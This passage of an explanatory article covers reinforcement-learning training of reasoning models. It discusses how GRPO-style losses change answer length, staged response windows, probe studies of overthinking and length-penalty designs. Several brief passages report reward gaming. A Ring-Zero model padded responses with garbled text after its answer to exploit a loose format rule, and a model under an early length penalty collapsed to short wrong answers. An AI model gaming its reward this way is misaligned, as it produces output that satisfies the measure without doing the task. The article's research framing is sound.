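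When the team trained the same model with GRPO on the four problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, and all the answers in each group were wrong, so every score was zero. That left only GRPO's penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, and Fatemi and colleagues think that short answers incurred less of it. On eight easy problems, the scores also became zero once the model solved all of them every time, and learning stalled. PPO doesn't score answers relative to their group, so it continues to penalize wrong answers even when every answer is wrong.

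Their second theorem concerns the token that ends an answer. If a GRPO answer has a negative score, lowering that token's probability lowers the loss, which makes the model less likely to stop there. If the score is positive, raising the probability lowers the loss. The proof holds all the earlier tokens fixed. The last token then contributes −Aq/T to the loss, which is positive when A is negative and falls as q falls.

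Because T is only a positive constant in this argument, the result holds whether or not the loss divides by length. This may help explain why answers still grew under Dr. GRPO. But the theorem covers only one token among thousands. The same update also lowers the probability of every other token in the wrong answer, and each of those tokens continued the answer instead of ending it. The proof shows a push towards longer answers, but not that this push outweighs the effect on the other tokens.

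An experiment on a number puzzle suggests that dividing rewards by their standard deviation can lengthen a weak model's answers. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained small models to combine given numbers into a target, such as 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1, and a correct one earned another 0.9. At first the 1.5-billion-parameter model was almost never right, so nearly all its rewards were 0 or 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation made the differences between these rewards up to 20 times larger, and answers lengthened faster and remained longer than without the division.

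When Park and colleagues kept only the positive scores, length followed the run without the division, but when they kept only the negative scores, the lengthening returned. They conclude that negative updates made the end-of-answer token so unlikely that the model kept writing after it had answered. The extra text didn't improve accuracy. With the division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.85 without it, while a 3-billion-parameter model finished about the same either way.

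This result also makes the evidence for Dr. GRPO harder to interpret, because Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions at once. Some of the shortening they attribute to removing the division by length may have come from removing the division by the standard deviation.

The third theorem by Fatemi and colleagues compares a short and a long correct answer to the same question, which have equal scores and differ from the first token. With the divided loss, the push on that token is inversely proportional to the answer's length, so the shorter answer generally gets stronger reinforcement. If the answers are 1,000 and 4,000 tokens long, the push is four times as strong for the shorter one, before adjusting for how likely each first token already was and for the network's internal structure.

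Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless object that the argument of Liu, Chen and colleagues is misleading because it considers only the division by length, when a longer answer also increases the sum over tokens. They are right about the total push, which is −0.775 for both wrong answers in the table. But the original argument and the third theorem both depend on the push per token, which does shrink with length. Both groups still predict that wrong answers make a model write more and right answers make it write less.

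They also agree that this should lengthen reasoning on training questions where most attempts fail, and eventually shorten it on questions the model sometimes gets right. To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the starting model solved 37.5, 25 and 16 per cent of the time. With both algorithms, answers became shorter as accuracy rose in all three sets. The starting model had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so its own answers had plenty of room to shorten.

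Accuracy still plays a part in their account. They suggest that failures first push the model to write more, that the extra text sometimes leads to a right answer, and that the reward then reinforces that text regardless of length. On this view, the arithmetic produces the longer attempts, and the successful ones persist because there is no penalty per token.

### Growth on questions the model already solves

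Some of the clearest evidence of wasted length comes from the 104-billion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero*. Its answers to simple questions that it got right at the first attempt grew longer throughout training. They should have stayed short if the model used extra tokens only where they helped. Tang and colleagues call this "length inertia" and attribute it to the summed loss, which gives more total credit to longer answers, so that writing more becomes a safe way to earn reward.

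A solved question is unlikely to cause this growth on its own, because a group of answers that are all correct adds nothing to the main update. The growth probably spreads from other questions, since one network writes all the answers and an update that encourages extra checking on a hard problem can encourage it on an easy one too. To write longer answers only where the extra length helps, the model would have to learn which questions those are, and training that doesn't penalize extra tokens does little to teach it that.

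The team also compared response windows of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the larger window, answers were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only slightly higher. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model fills whatever space it has. But when training doesn't penalise length, a small gain in reward is enough to favour longer answers, so that gain alone could explain the doubling. The stronger evidence for their view is that length increased across all kinds of problems, instead of mainly on the hard ones.

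In another test, a model in *Ring-Zero* lengthened its responses with garbled text rather than more reasoning. The reward had one part for correctness and one for format, and a loose version of the format rule required only that the model put its reasoning between a pair of markers. Responses lengthened rapidly while the reward stayed level, and the team found by reading them that the garbled text continued endlessly after the answer. A stricter rule also required a second pair of markers around the answer and then the token that ends the text. Only responses that stopped properly then earned any credit, and the runaway growth disappeared.

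With both the loose rule and the number puzzle, the problem arose after the model had given its answer, when the reward no longer depended on what it wrote.

### Enlarging the response window in stages

Because a model may use all the length it is allowed, many developers start with a small response window and enlarge it during training. Tang and colleagues began at 4,000 tokens and doubled the window every 800 training steps until it reached 64,000. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent, a different team from the one behind *SimpleRL-Zoo*, went from 2,048 tokens to 24,576. They said they did this to keep responses from growing too long and to speed up training. DeepScaleR, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models, also used staged windows.

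Much of the benefit is saved compute. Tang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question. If every answer ran to the cap, one question would take 64,000 tokens with the first window and about a million with the last. Early in training, a model often rambles or fails to stop, and a small window limits the compute each of those failures uses. It also gives the model an incentive to finish, because an answer that hits the cap usually gets no reward.

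Keeping the window small also has a drawback. In the example with two styles, only the short style can earn reward under a 2,000-token window. Raising the cap to 8,000 lets the long style reach its answers and compete at 55 per cent against the short style's 40. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports this problem in a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model's answers lengthened during training only if the window was long enough, and the paper set it to 700 tokens, far fewer than in *Ring-Zero*. If a small window lasts too long, training may also weaken long styles that would have done better later, so the timing of each increase matters.

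Enlarging the window in stages also affects how to read a length curve. During the first 2,800 steps of the trillion-parameter run, answers lengthened steadily and the reward rose. Over those same steps, the developers doubled the window three times, from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and used the summed loss to encourage longer answers. The model did learn to use the extra room, but the length curve also reflects the developers' choices.

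## Does the extra reasoning make answers more accurate?

Reasoning before answering makes models far more accurate. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six open reasoning models 963 questions in maths, science and programming. The models were right 36 per cent of the time when they had to answer immediately, and 72 per cent when they could reason for up to 32,768 tokens. But that comparison doesn't show whether the last few thousand tokens of a long chain helped, and training can lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

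A model is overthinking when it reasons past the point where more tokens improve its answer. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 and reaches 4,042 after 60 tokens. If it spends another 140 tokens checking the result and still answers 4,042, the overthinking is wasteful, because 70 per cent of the tokens did not improve the answer. If it makes an error while checking and changes its answer to 4,142, the overthinking is harmful. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, draw the same distinction but call the wasteful kind "verbose".

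To measure either kind, researchers cut the chain of thought partway through, add the marker that ends the reasoning and make the model answer at once. Repeating this early-stopping probe at different points along one chain shows how the answer changes as the reasoning proceeds. The waste is the share of tokens that come after the answer was at its best, and the harm is the accuracy lost between that point and the end.

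### Wrong answers are longer, but so are hard questions

Fatemi and colleagues compared the lengths of right and wrong answers without using probes. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its 1,858 right answers averaged 3,204 tokens and its 142 wrong answers averaged 10,436. On AIME 2024, the averages were 6,953 and 14,576. Phi-4 writes much shorter answers but showed the same pattern on MATH-500, averaging 529 tokens for right answers and 1,107 for wrong ones. They describe this as a strong correlation between brevity and accuracy.

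Wrong answers do tend to be longer than right ones, but this is weak evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. It writes 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 76 right, and it writes 12,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 10 right. Its right answers then average about 3,200 tokens and its wrong answers about 9,100, which is close to the measured gap. In this example, the gap arises only because hard questions take more tokens and produce more errors.

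Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, compared right and wrong answers of similar length. They sorted 960 answers to AIME 2024 problems from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model into five groups by length and counted how often the model recalculated a number it already had. In the shortest group, this happened 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong answers and 4.9 times in right ones. Wrong answers contained more recalculation in every group except the longest, so they differ from right answers in more than length. But the repetition may be a symptom of failure, because a model may repeat its calculations when it is stuck on a problem it can't solve.

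The same model's answers to hard problems fell into two clusters. Those that ended within 2,000 tokens were right 88 per cent of the time, while those that ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6 per cent of the time. Cutting off the long answers would save many tokens, but it would make few of them right unless they had contained a right answer earlier.

Researchers also can't easily correct for difficulty, because length tracks it imperfectly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which models reasoned longer as problems got harder but, beyond some level of difficulty, reasoned less, even when they had tokens left. It also covers work linking the length of a reasoning chain to how closely the problem resembles the training data. To learn how length affects accuracy, researchers have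 to change the length and compare the answers.

### Training the same model to different lengths

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, by Daisuke Nohara, Taishi Nakamura and Rio Yokota, comes closer to such an experiment. They trained each of three small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, in several separate runs on the same problems for the same number of steps. The runs differed in how they controlled answer length, mostly through length penalties of different strengths. The resulting versions of each model were alike except that some wrote much longer answers than others.

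In many of these families, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. In the family trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, the best model on AIME 2024 scored 24.7 per cent with answers averaging about 6,600 tokens, while the model trained without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with over 12,000. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about one and a half problems. But accuracy also peaked in the 1.5-billion-parameter family, on all four maths tests and both programming tests.

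While the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell, something else kept improving. Nohara and colleagues had each model answer every problem 16 or 64 times and checked whether its most common answer was right. This share generally continued to rise with length, even where single answers were getting worse. Both can happen at once, as an example with two problems and ten answers to each shows:

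| | Model with short answers | Model with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 right, 1 wrong | 6 right, 4 wrong in different ways |
| Problem B | 3 right, 5 with the same wrong answer, 2 with others | 4 right, 3 with the same wrong answer, 3 with others |
| Single answers that are right | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Problems whose most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The long-answer model has learned enough about problem B that the right answer is now its most common one. But its answers to both problems are more scattered, and it loses more accuracy on A than it gains on B. The share of answers that differ from the most common one is 30 per cent for the short model and 50 per cent for the long one. In the real experiments, this scatter rose steadily with length for the 4-billion-parameter family. For the two smaller families, it was usually high for both very short and very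 long answers, because models with very short answers often had no consistent answer.

Someone who can run many attempts per question may therefore prefer the long-answer model, because majority voting would recover the benefit that single answers miss. Majority voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score by almost nine points. However, it uses a lot of compute, since ten attempts at 12,000 tokens each come to 120,000 tokens for one question.

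The peak did not appear in every case. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the maths tests, accuracy rose with length throughout the range for two of the three families, from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent in one and from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent in the other. Nohara and colleagues think it plausible that even their longest answers were too short for this test. With Qwen3-1.7B, the model trained without a penalty did as well as the best penalised model, or slightly better.

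The team tested two other explanations for the peak, using the 1.5-billion-parameter family. The peak remained when they gave every run the same computing time instead of the same number of steps. It also remained when they doubled the test-time answer limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Most answers that exceeded the smaller limit also exceeded the larger one, so they probably would never have finished. These unfinished answers count as wrong and could account for part of the decline. A length penalty may also change more about a model than how much it writes, so the experiment doesn't show that length explains the whole difference in accuracy.

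The training reward counted only whether each answer was right. If answers grew only because longer attempts succeeded more often, then without a penalty they should have stopped growing near the most accurate length. But on AIME 2024, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers grew to almost twice that length. Dividing each answer's loss by its length can't explain this, because this run gave every token equal weight in the loss. Other features of the update may have made answers longer, or the most accurate length may have been greater for the training problems than for AIME 2024.

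### Probing one chain at many points

Early-stopping probes follow a single chain, so they avoid comparing different models. Guan and colleagues sampled 16 chains per question from each of their six models and cut every chain at intervals of roughly 256 tokens. At each cut, the model answered 16 times, and they measured accuracy as the share of correct answers. They counted the tokens after the earliest point of highest accuracy as redundant and recorded how far accuracy had dropped by the end of the chain.

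Averaged over four groups of tests, the redundant share ranged from 41 per cent of the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B to 74 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The loss of accuracy ranged from 5.6 points for the same Qwen model to 13.4 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The tests differed even more than the models did:

| Test | Right with no reasoning | Right with full reasoning | Reasoning after the best point | Accuracy lost after the best point |
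|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

Much of a model's reasoning can evidently be wasted without doing much harm to accuracy. On MATH-500, almost four fifths of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, yet it lowered accuracy by less than two points. Late in the chains, most steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, falls became more common relative to gains.

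Part of the average nine-point loss comes from the way Guan and colleagues measured it, so it is weaker evidence for stopping models sooner than it seems. They compare the end of each chain with the best point on that chain. The end can never beat the best point, so variation can show up only as a loss.

Chance produces some of that variation. If the model's true accuracy is 50 per cent at each of 20 points along a chain, and 16 answers are sampled at each point, some points will score above 50 per cent by luck. The best of the 20 will score about 73 per cent on average, so the chain will seem to have lost 23 points even though its true accuracy never changed. Sampling more answers at each point would shrink the error. Guan and colleagues tested this by discarding some of their answers. The measured loss was 11.1 points with 4 answers at each point, 9.9 with 8 and 9.0 with all 16. The redundant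 share also fell, from 74.7 to 64.3 per cent. Both figures were still falling at 16 answers, so the true values are probably lower.

The measure also overstates the loss from continuing because it picks each chain's best point in hindsight, and more probes would not fix this. Suppose ten chains each have a 50 per cent chance of giving the right answer at the halfway point, and by the end five are certain to give the right answer and five a wrong one. Average accuracy is 50 per cent at both points, so continuing neither helps nor hurts. But the measure shows no loss for the five that succeeded and a loss of 50 points for the five that failed, an average of 25, even though nobody could have known at the halfway point which chains to stop.

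In the same experiment, stopping each chain at its best point, chosen with knowledge of the right answers, would raise average accuracy from 72 to about 81 per cent. Choosing one token limit per question for all 16 chains, also with knowledge of the right answers, would raise it to only about 76 per cent. Much of the apparent loss thus depends on the course that an individual chain happened to take.

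Calling tokens redundant also involves hindsight. A check that confirms a right answer doesn't change it, but the model may not have had enough evidence that the answer was right before the check. The long flat stretches at the end of these chains resemble Bostrom's agent recounting its 32 paperclips.

### Continuing from a right answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the harm from continued reasoning without selecting chains by whether their final answers were right. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve MATH-500 problems with a cap of 4,096 tokens and probed its answer every 512 tokens. If a probe within the first 2,048 tokens gave the right answer, they had the model continue from the first such point four times. The answer at that point was always right, so every wrong final answer was a loss caused by continuing.

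Across the 379 of these points, continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of them, all four new chains kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. New chains kept the right answer 47.9 per cent of the time from the 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong, compared with 98.0 per cent from the rest. In a larger set of 2,936 fresh chains, 3.4 per cent had the right answer early but ended with a wrong one, and ten problems accounted for 40 per cent of those cases.

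Harmful overthinking therefore occurs in this model, but it is uncommon. The experiment's design also favours early stopping, because it looks only at moments when the current answer is already right. A model working on a new question can't be sure its current answer is right, and if that answer is wrong, continuing can only correct it or leave it wrong.

A second experiment found that further reasoning can correct a mistake. At 90 of the points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction, which pointed to a supposed error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 32.2 per cent of the time. When it continued reasoning, it was right 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the false correction.

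### Why accuracy seems to fall as chains get longer

Zhou and colleagues also examined a common kind of graph, which plots accuracy against tokens spent and seems to show models getting worse as they reason. Each point on these graphs averages only the chains still running at that length. If four chains are running and three have the right answer, accuracy is 75 per cent. If two of the correct chains then finish, only one of the remaining two is right, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent although no answer has changed.

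They separated this effect from real changes in accuracy by following the same chains from one probe to the next. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among running chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Over the four intervals in that range, the chains that kept going improved by a total of 8.5 points, but finished chains dropping out, most of them with right answers, lowered the average by 16.8 points. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average fell by 4.4 points because the 24.4-point drop from chains leaving outweighed a 20.0-point gain among those that continued.

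The pattern held in six models from three families, and also on a set of olympiad problems. The evidence is weaker at greater lengths. When the team raised the cap to 16,384 tokens for the smallest model, the chains still running gained 7.9 points beyond the first 4,096 tokens, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8. Very long reasoning might improve accuracy, leave it unchanged, or slightly reduce it.

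These corrected figures matter for the comparison with the oracle because they show that extra computation leads to more right answers on the questions where the model is still working. They don't explain away the peak that Nohara and colleagues found. That result averages all of a model's answers, long and short, so it can't be distorted by finished chains dropping out. Zhou and colleagues followed a fixed model as it reasoned further, whereas Nohara and colleagues compared models whose reasoning had grown longer through training. A model can gain from continuing a particular chain even if training it to write long chains in general has made its answers less consistent.

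### How far the probing results agree

Guan and colleagues report large losses from overthinking and Zhou and colleagues report small ones, but their results nearly match on the one test both teams used. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, Guan and colleagues measured a loss of 2.8 points after the best stopping point. Zhou and colleagues calculated that perfect stopping, with knowledge of the right answers, would raise the same model's score by 2.5 points. However, Zhou and colleagues used only the two hardest levels of the test, a compressed copy of the model and a cap of 4,096 tokens, and their estimate comes from 80 chains, with an interval from 0 to 6.2 points. The close match is partly luck, but both teams found a loss of a few points at most on competition maths.

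Both teams also found that models waste many tokens, but their estimates differ. Perfect stopping saved 39 per cent of the tokens in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, while Guan and colleagues counted 82 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 as redundant. Much of the difference probably comes from where the probes began. Guan and colleagues first probed before any reasoning, when this model already answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues first probed at 512 tokens and left out the easier questions.

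The large losses in the Guan results come from science and programming questions, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. Chains on those questions may be less stable, but the type of answer may also inflate the measured losses. A GPQA question has four options, so a chain cut off at a random point can give the right one by luck. On LiveCodeBench, the model writes a new program at every probe, and two programs written after the same reasoning may not both pass the tests. AIME answers are single numbers that usually follow directly from the working. Models got about as many AIME questions right as GPQA questions, yet the measured loss on AIME was less than a third as large. Restarting chains from their best points on GPQA, as Zhou and colleagues did on MATH-500, would show how much of the 17-point loss is real.

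### Harder questions and the first right answer

The largest estimates of harm come from Caldarella and colleagues, who probed each chain after every line of reasoning and stopped it at the first line from which the model gave the right answer. On this measure, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent on GPQA and from 58.3 to 91.7 per cent on AIME 2025. In a third of its AIME chains, the model could have answered correctly at some point but ended with a wrong answer.

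This stopping rule uses the answer key and can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The gain in accuracy therefore always equals the rate of harmful overthinking, so it isn't independent evidence that stopping would help. The rule also treats one lucky probe as proof that the model knew the answer. Qwen3 averaged about 372 lines on each AIME problem, which gave it about 372 chances to guess right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 372 blind, independent guesses would include the right one about 31 per cent of the time. Real probes repeat the same answer many times, so there are fewer separate guesses, but those guesses are better than blind. Guan and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by taking 16 answers at each point, and they found a loss of 4.9 points on AIME.

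Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the whole explanation. In models that answer questions about images, chains lost a right answer in 24 per cent of solved cases on free-form questions and 11 per cent on multiple-choice ones. Lucky guesses should be easier on multiple choice, so if luck were the only cause, the multiple-choice rate should be higher. But the free-form questions may also have been harder, which would make chains more likely to lose a right answer.

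They also tested stopping without the answer key, by ending each chain once its answer had stayed the same for two lines in a row. This shortened the reasoning from 17.2 lines to 5.1 on average and lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 63.2 per cent. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 practical stopping rules on their smallest model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. When an answer stays the same for a while, it may be final, or the model may be about to find a mistake in it.

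Caldarella and colleagues used another model to classify 4,842 cases from the image tests in which a model abandoned a right answer. The common failures were misreading the image and reaching a conclusion that the reasoning did not support. Calculation errors were not the largest category for any model on any test.

It remains uncertain how often longer reasoning turns a right answer wrong on hard text-only problems. Zhou and colleagues ran their 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 and found no chain that lost an early right answer, but the model was too weak for this to be strong evidence. Of 120 chains, 88 per cent hit the 4,096-token cap and only 12 reached a right answer early enough to lose it, so the true rate could be as high as about 25 per cent.

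## Can training teach a model to stop sooner, and at what cost?

Models often keep reasoning long after they reach their best answer, so developers have tried to make them stop sooner. Telling a model to use fewer tokens does not always work. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) told R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to solve MATH-500 problems in fewer than 256 tokens, and it averaged 3,435, compared with 3,815 when they allowed 4,096.

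Developers therefore change the training, usually by adding a length penalty to the reward. This works like a modest penalty on each recount, which would make Bostrom's paperclip agent stop recounting its paperclips.

### A penalty relative to other right answers

Arora and Zanette leave the reward for a wrong answer at 0 and reduce the reward for a right one according to its length:

R = 1 − α·σ(z), where z = (length − μ)/s

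Here μ is the average length of the model's right answers to the same question, and s is their standard deviation. The software estimates both from the answers the model has just written. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answers to a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2:

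| Right answer | Length | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3,000 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.946 |
| Average | 4,000 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Long | 5,000 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.854 |
| Extremely long | 10,000 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.800 |

A right answer's reward never falls below 1 − α, however long the answer is, so it always earns more than a wrong one. Answers are compared only with others to the same question, so a hard question carries no extra penalty for needing more tokens.

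When the reward is only 1 or 0, a question the model always gets right contributes nothing to the update, because every answer earns the same reward. The length penalty changes this. For example, three right answers of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens score +0.046, 0 and −0.046 after the software subtracts their average, so the update favours the shortest.

The formula has no target length, so the pressure to shorten answers continues for as long as correct answers differ in length. Once the average falls to 3,000 tokens, for example, a 3,000-token answer earns 0.900, down from 0.946. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* describes a related method that instead changes the reward in steps around a target length.

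In theory, the length penalty should not reduce accuracy. Arora and Zanette prove that a model would earn the highest reward by always giving the shortest right answer, provided it could adjust its answers to each question independently and was able to answer every question correctly. In practice, one network produces all the answers, so the shortening can spread from easy questions to hard ones.

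GRPO can also make the length penalty far too strong, because it divides each answer's score (its reward minus the group average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose every answer in a group is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer scores (α/2)/(α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73. Because α cancels out, a tiny penalty favors short answers as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out.

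### How much accuracy the shorter answers lose

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems with several values of α. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer and the share of correct answers.

| α | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% |
| 0 | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% |
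| 0.1 | 528 tokens, 90.3% | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% |
| 0.2 | 263 tokens, 87.2% | 2,121 tokens, 89.1% | 9,410 tokens, 52.3% |
| 0.4 | 133 tokens, 83.6% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% |

At α = 0.2, answers became 83 per cent shorter on the school problems and 27 per cent shorter on AIME, and accuracy fell by four to five points on all three tests. Arora and Zanette think answers to the easy questions shortened most because the model had wasted more tokens on them. When they asked the original model for 1 + 1, it wrote more than a page that covered binary numbers, the axioms of arithmetic and Roman numerals, while the model trained at α = 0.4 answered in a few sentences.

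The penalty did not cause all of the shortening, since answers also became shorter without it (α = 0). Arora and Zanette traced this to their software dividing the loss by answer length, which favours short answers when most answers are right. Without that division, the average reduction at α = 0 fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent.

Scores fell more for a weaker model on a task outside its training. On logical deduction puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter version's score fell from 45.0 to 31.4 per cent at α = 0.2, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost only about two points. The penalty accounts for only part of the smaller model's fall, because training without a penalty also lowered its score, to 39.0 per cent, and its results varied a lot between runs.

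Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that losses like these come from poor training, not from the simplicity of the penalty. The NVIDIA team used the simplest penalty available, cutting answers off at a length limit, and changed the training algorithm in several ways, including normalising rewards across each batch of questions. This should avoid the problem with √3, because a batch usually contains both right and wrong answers. Answers became over 70 per cent shorter, and accuracy was higher than with any earlier method in their comparison.

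### Pressing harder on easy questions

If a model always solves a question, it probably has tokens to spare there, while a question it usually fails may need all the tokens it can get. Adaptive penalties use this difference. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests one that Xiang and colleagues devised in 2025:

R = correct − β · length · max(accuracy, 1/G)

The term "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, G is the number of answers in the group, and accuracy is the share of them that are right. Suppose β is 0.00002 and the group has eight answers. A 4,000-token answer then loses 0.08 if all eight are right and 0.01 if only one is. The 1/G keeps the penalty at 0.01 when every answer is wrong. The penalty on a question rises automatically as the model gets better at it.

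DRPO, another method in the comparison, leaves the reward alone and gives each right answer a weight in the update:

weight = exp((1 − length/C)/λ)

C is the response window and λ controls how strongly the method favours short answers. With a window of 16,000 tokens and λ = 0.5, a right answer of 4,000 tokens counts 2.7 times as much as one of 12,000. The learning signal for a right answer is always positive, so this method never makes a right answer less likely because it is long. Arora and Zanette's penalty can, as the score of −0.046 shows.

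Discounting gives a similar result more simply. It multiplies the final reward by a number slightly below 1 for every token. With a factor of 0.99999, a right answer keeps 99.0 per cent of its reward after 1,000 tokens and 90.5 per cent after 10,000, while a wrong answer still gets 0. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* interprets this as a small penalty per token.

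The strength of the penalty may matter more than the choice of formula. Nohara and colleagues applied Arora and Zanette's penalty, the adaptive penalty and DRPO to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. With all three, accuracy peaked at a medium length. The best strength differed between methods and models, and finding it took a manual search. Too strong a penalty can remove the incentive to solve hard problems. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that some formulas can push the reward for a long right answer towards zero, which is hardly more than a wrong answer earns.

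### When the penalty comes too early

Most methods penalise only right answers, because a penalty on wrong answers can teach a model to give up. The length reward for Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how. For each answer it calculates

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

where the shortest and longest are taken from the group of answers to the same question. A right answer gets λ added to its reward, and a wrong answer gets it only if λ is negative. If correctness earns 1, the longest answer in a group therefore earns 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong, while the shortest earns 0 even if it is wrong. A long attempt with probability p of success earns p − 0.5 on average. Until the model succeeds more than half the time, it does better by giving a short wrong answer.

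Kimi's developers avoided the problem by training for correctness first and adding the penalty later. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, tested what happens without that delay. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on logic puzzles, with the penalty in force from the start, and its answers quickly collapsed to almost nothing. They then designed a penalty with three safeguards:

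- It applies only to right answers.
- It ignores differences within a tolerance, so on the logic puzzles a right answer up to 200 tokens longer than the shortest one loses nothing.
- It switches off whenever the model's accuracy on the current batch falls more than a set margin, usually five points, below its best so far.

The table compares results on the logic puzzles and in one of the three maths settings, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. Length is the average at the end of training.

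| Reward | Logic puzzles | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79%, 2,632 tokens | 47.2%, 3,072 tokens |
| Kimi penalty from the start | 9%, 33 tokens | 0%, 9 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's formula | 68%, 843 tokens | 35.5%, 1,537 tokens |
| Penalty with three safeguards | 93%, 535 tokens | 48.0%, 1,700 tokens |

Over all of training, the safeguarded penalty made answers 40 per cent shorter on the logic puzzles and 33 per cent shorter in this maths setting. In the other two maths settings, answers were 21 and 11 per cent shorter, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher. The 14-point gain on the puzzles is harder to explain. The model trained only for correctness averaged 2,632 tokens under a cap of 4,096, so some of its answers may have failed because they reached the cap.

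Arora and Zanette's formula also penalises only right answers, yet accuracy fell by almost 12 points when it was used in the maths setting. Arora and Zanette trained for only about 100 steps, and Yuan and colleagues trained for longer. A penalty that still applies after the useful shortening is done would probably do more damage in a longer run. The accuracy condition seems to prevent much of this damage. When Yuan and colleagues set its margin so wide that the penalty never switched off, answers became shorter and accuracy fell.

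Other developers have taken similar precautions. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the Light-R1 project limited the extra reward for short correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training, and that another group adjusts the strength of its penalty as accuracy changes.

Rewarding shorter answers can remove useful reasoning even when only right answers earn the bonus. Lee and colleagues added a small bonus of this kind while training their 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The model scored 58.5 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 61.8 per cent after plain GRPO, although its average over four maths tests was almost the same. They attribute the lower AIME score to weaker self-correction. An answer that makes and corrects a mistake is usually longer than one that was right all along, so it earns less credit.

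One method rewards corrections. It divides each chain at the points where the model states an answer, then reinforces stretches that lead to a right answer and discourages those that lead to a wrong one. A model trained with this method and Dr. GRPO scored 65.3 per cent on AIME 2024. It averaged 59.5 per cent over four tests, compared with 58.1 per cent for Dr. GRPO alone. The training targets harmful overthinking, so a chain may remain long if its extra reasoning corrects a mistake.

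### Shortening without a length penalty

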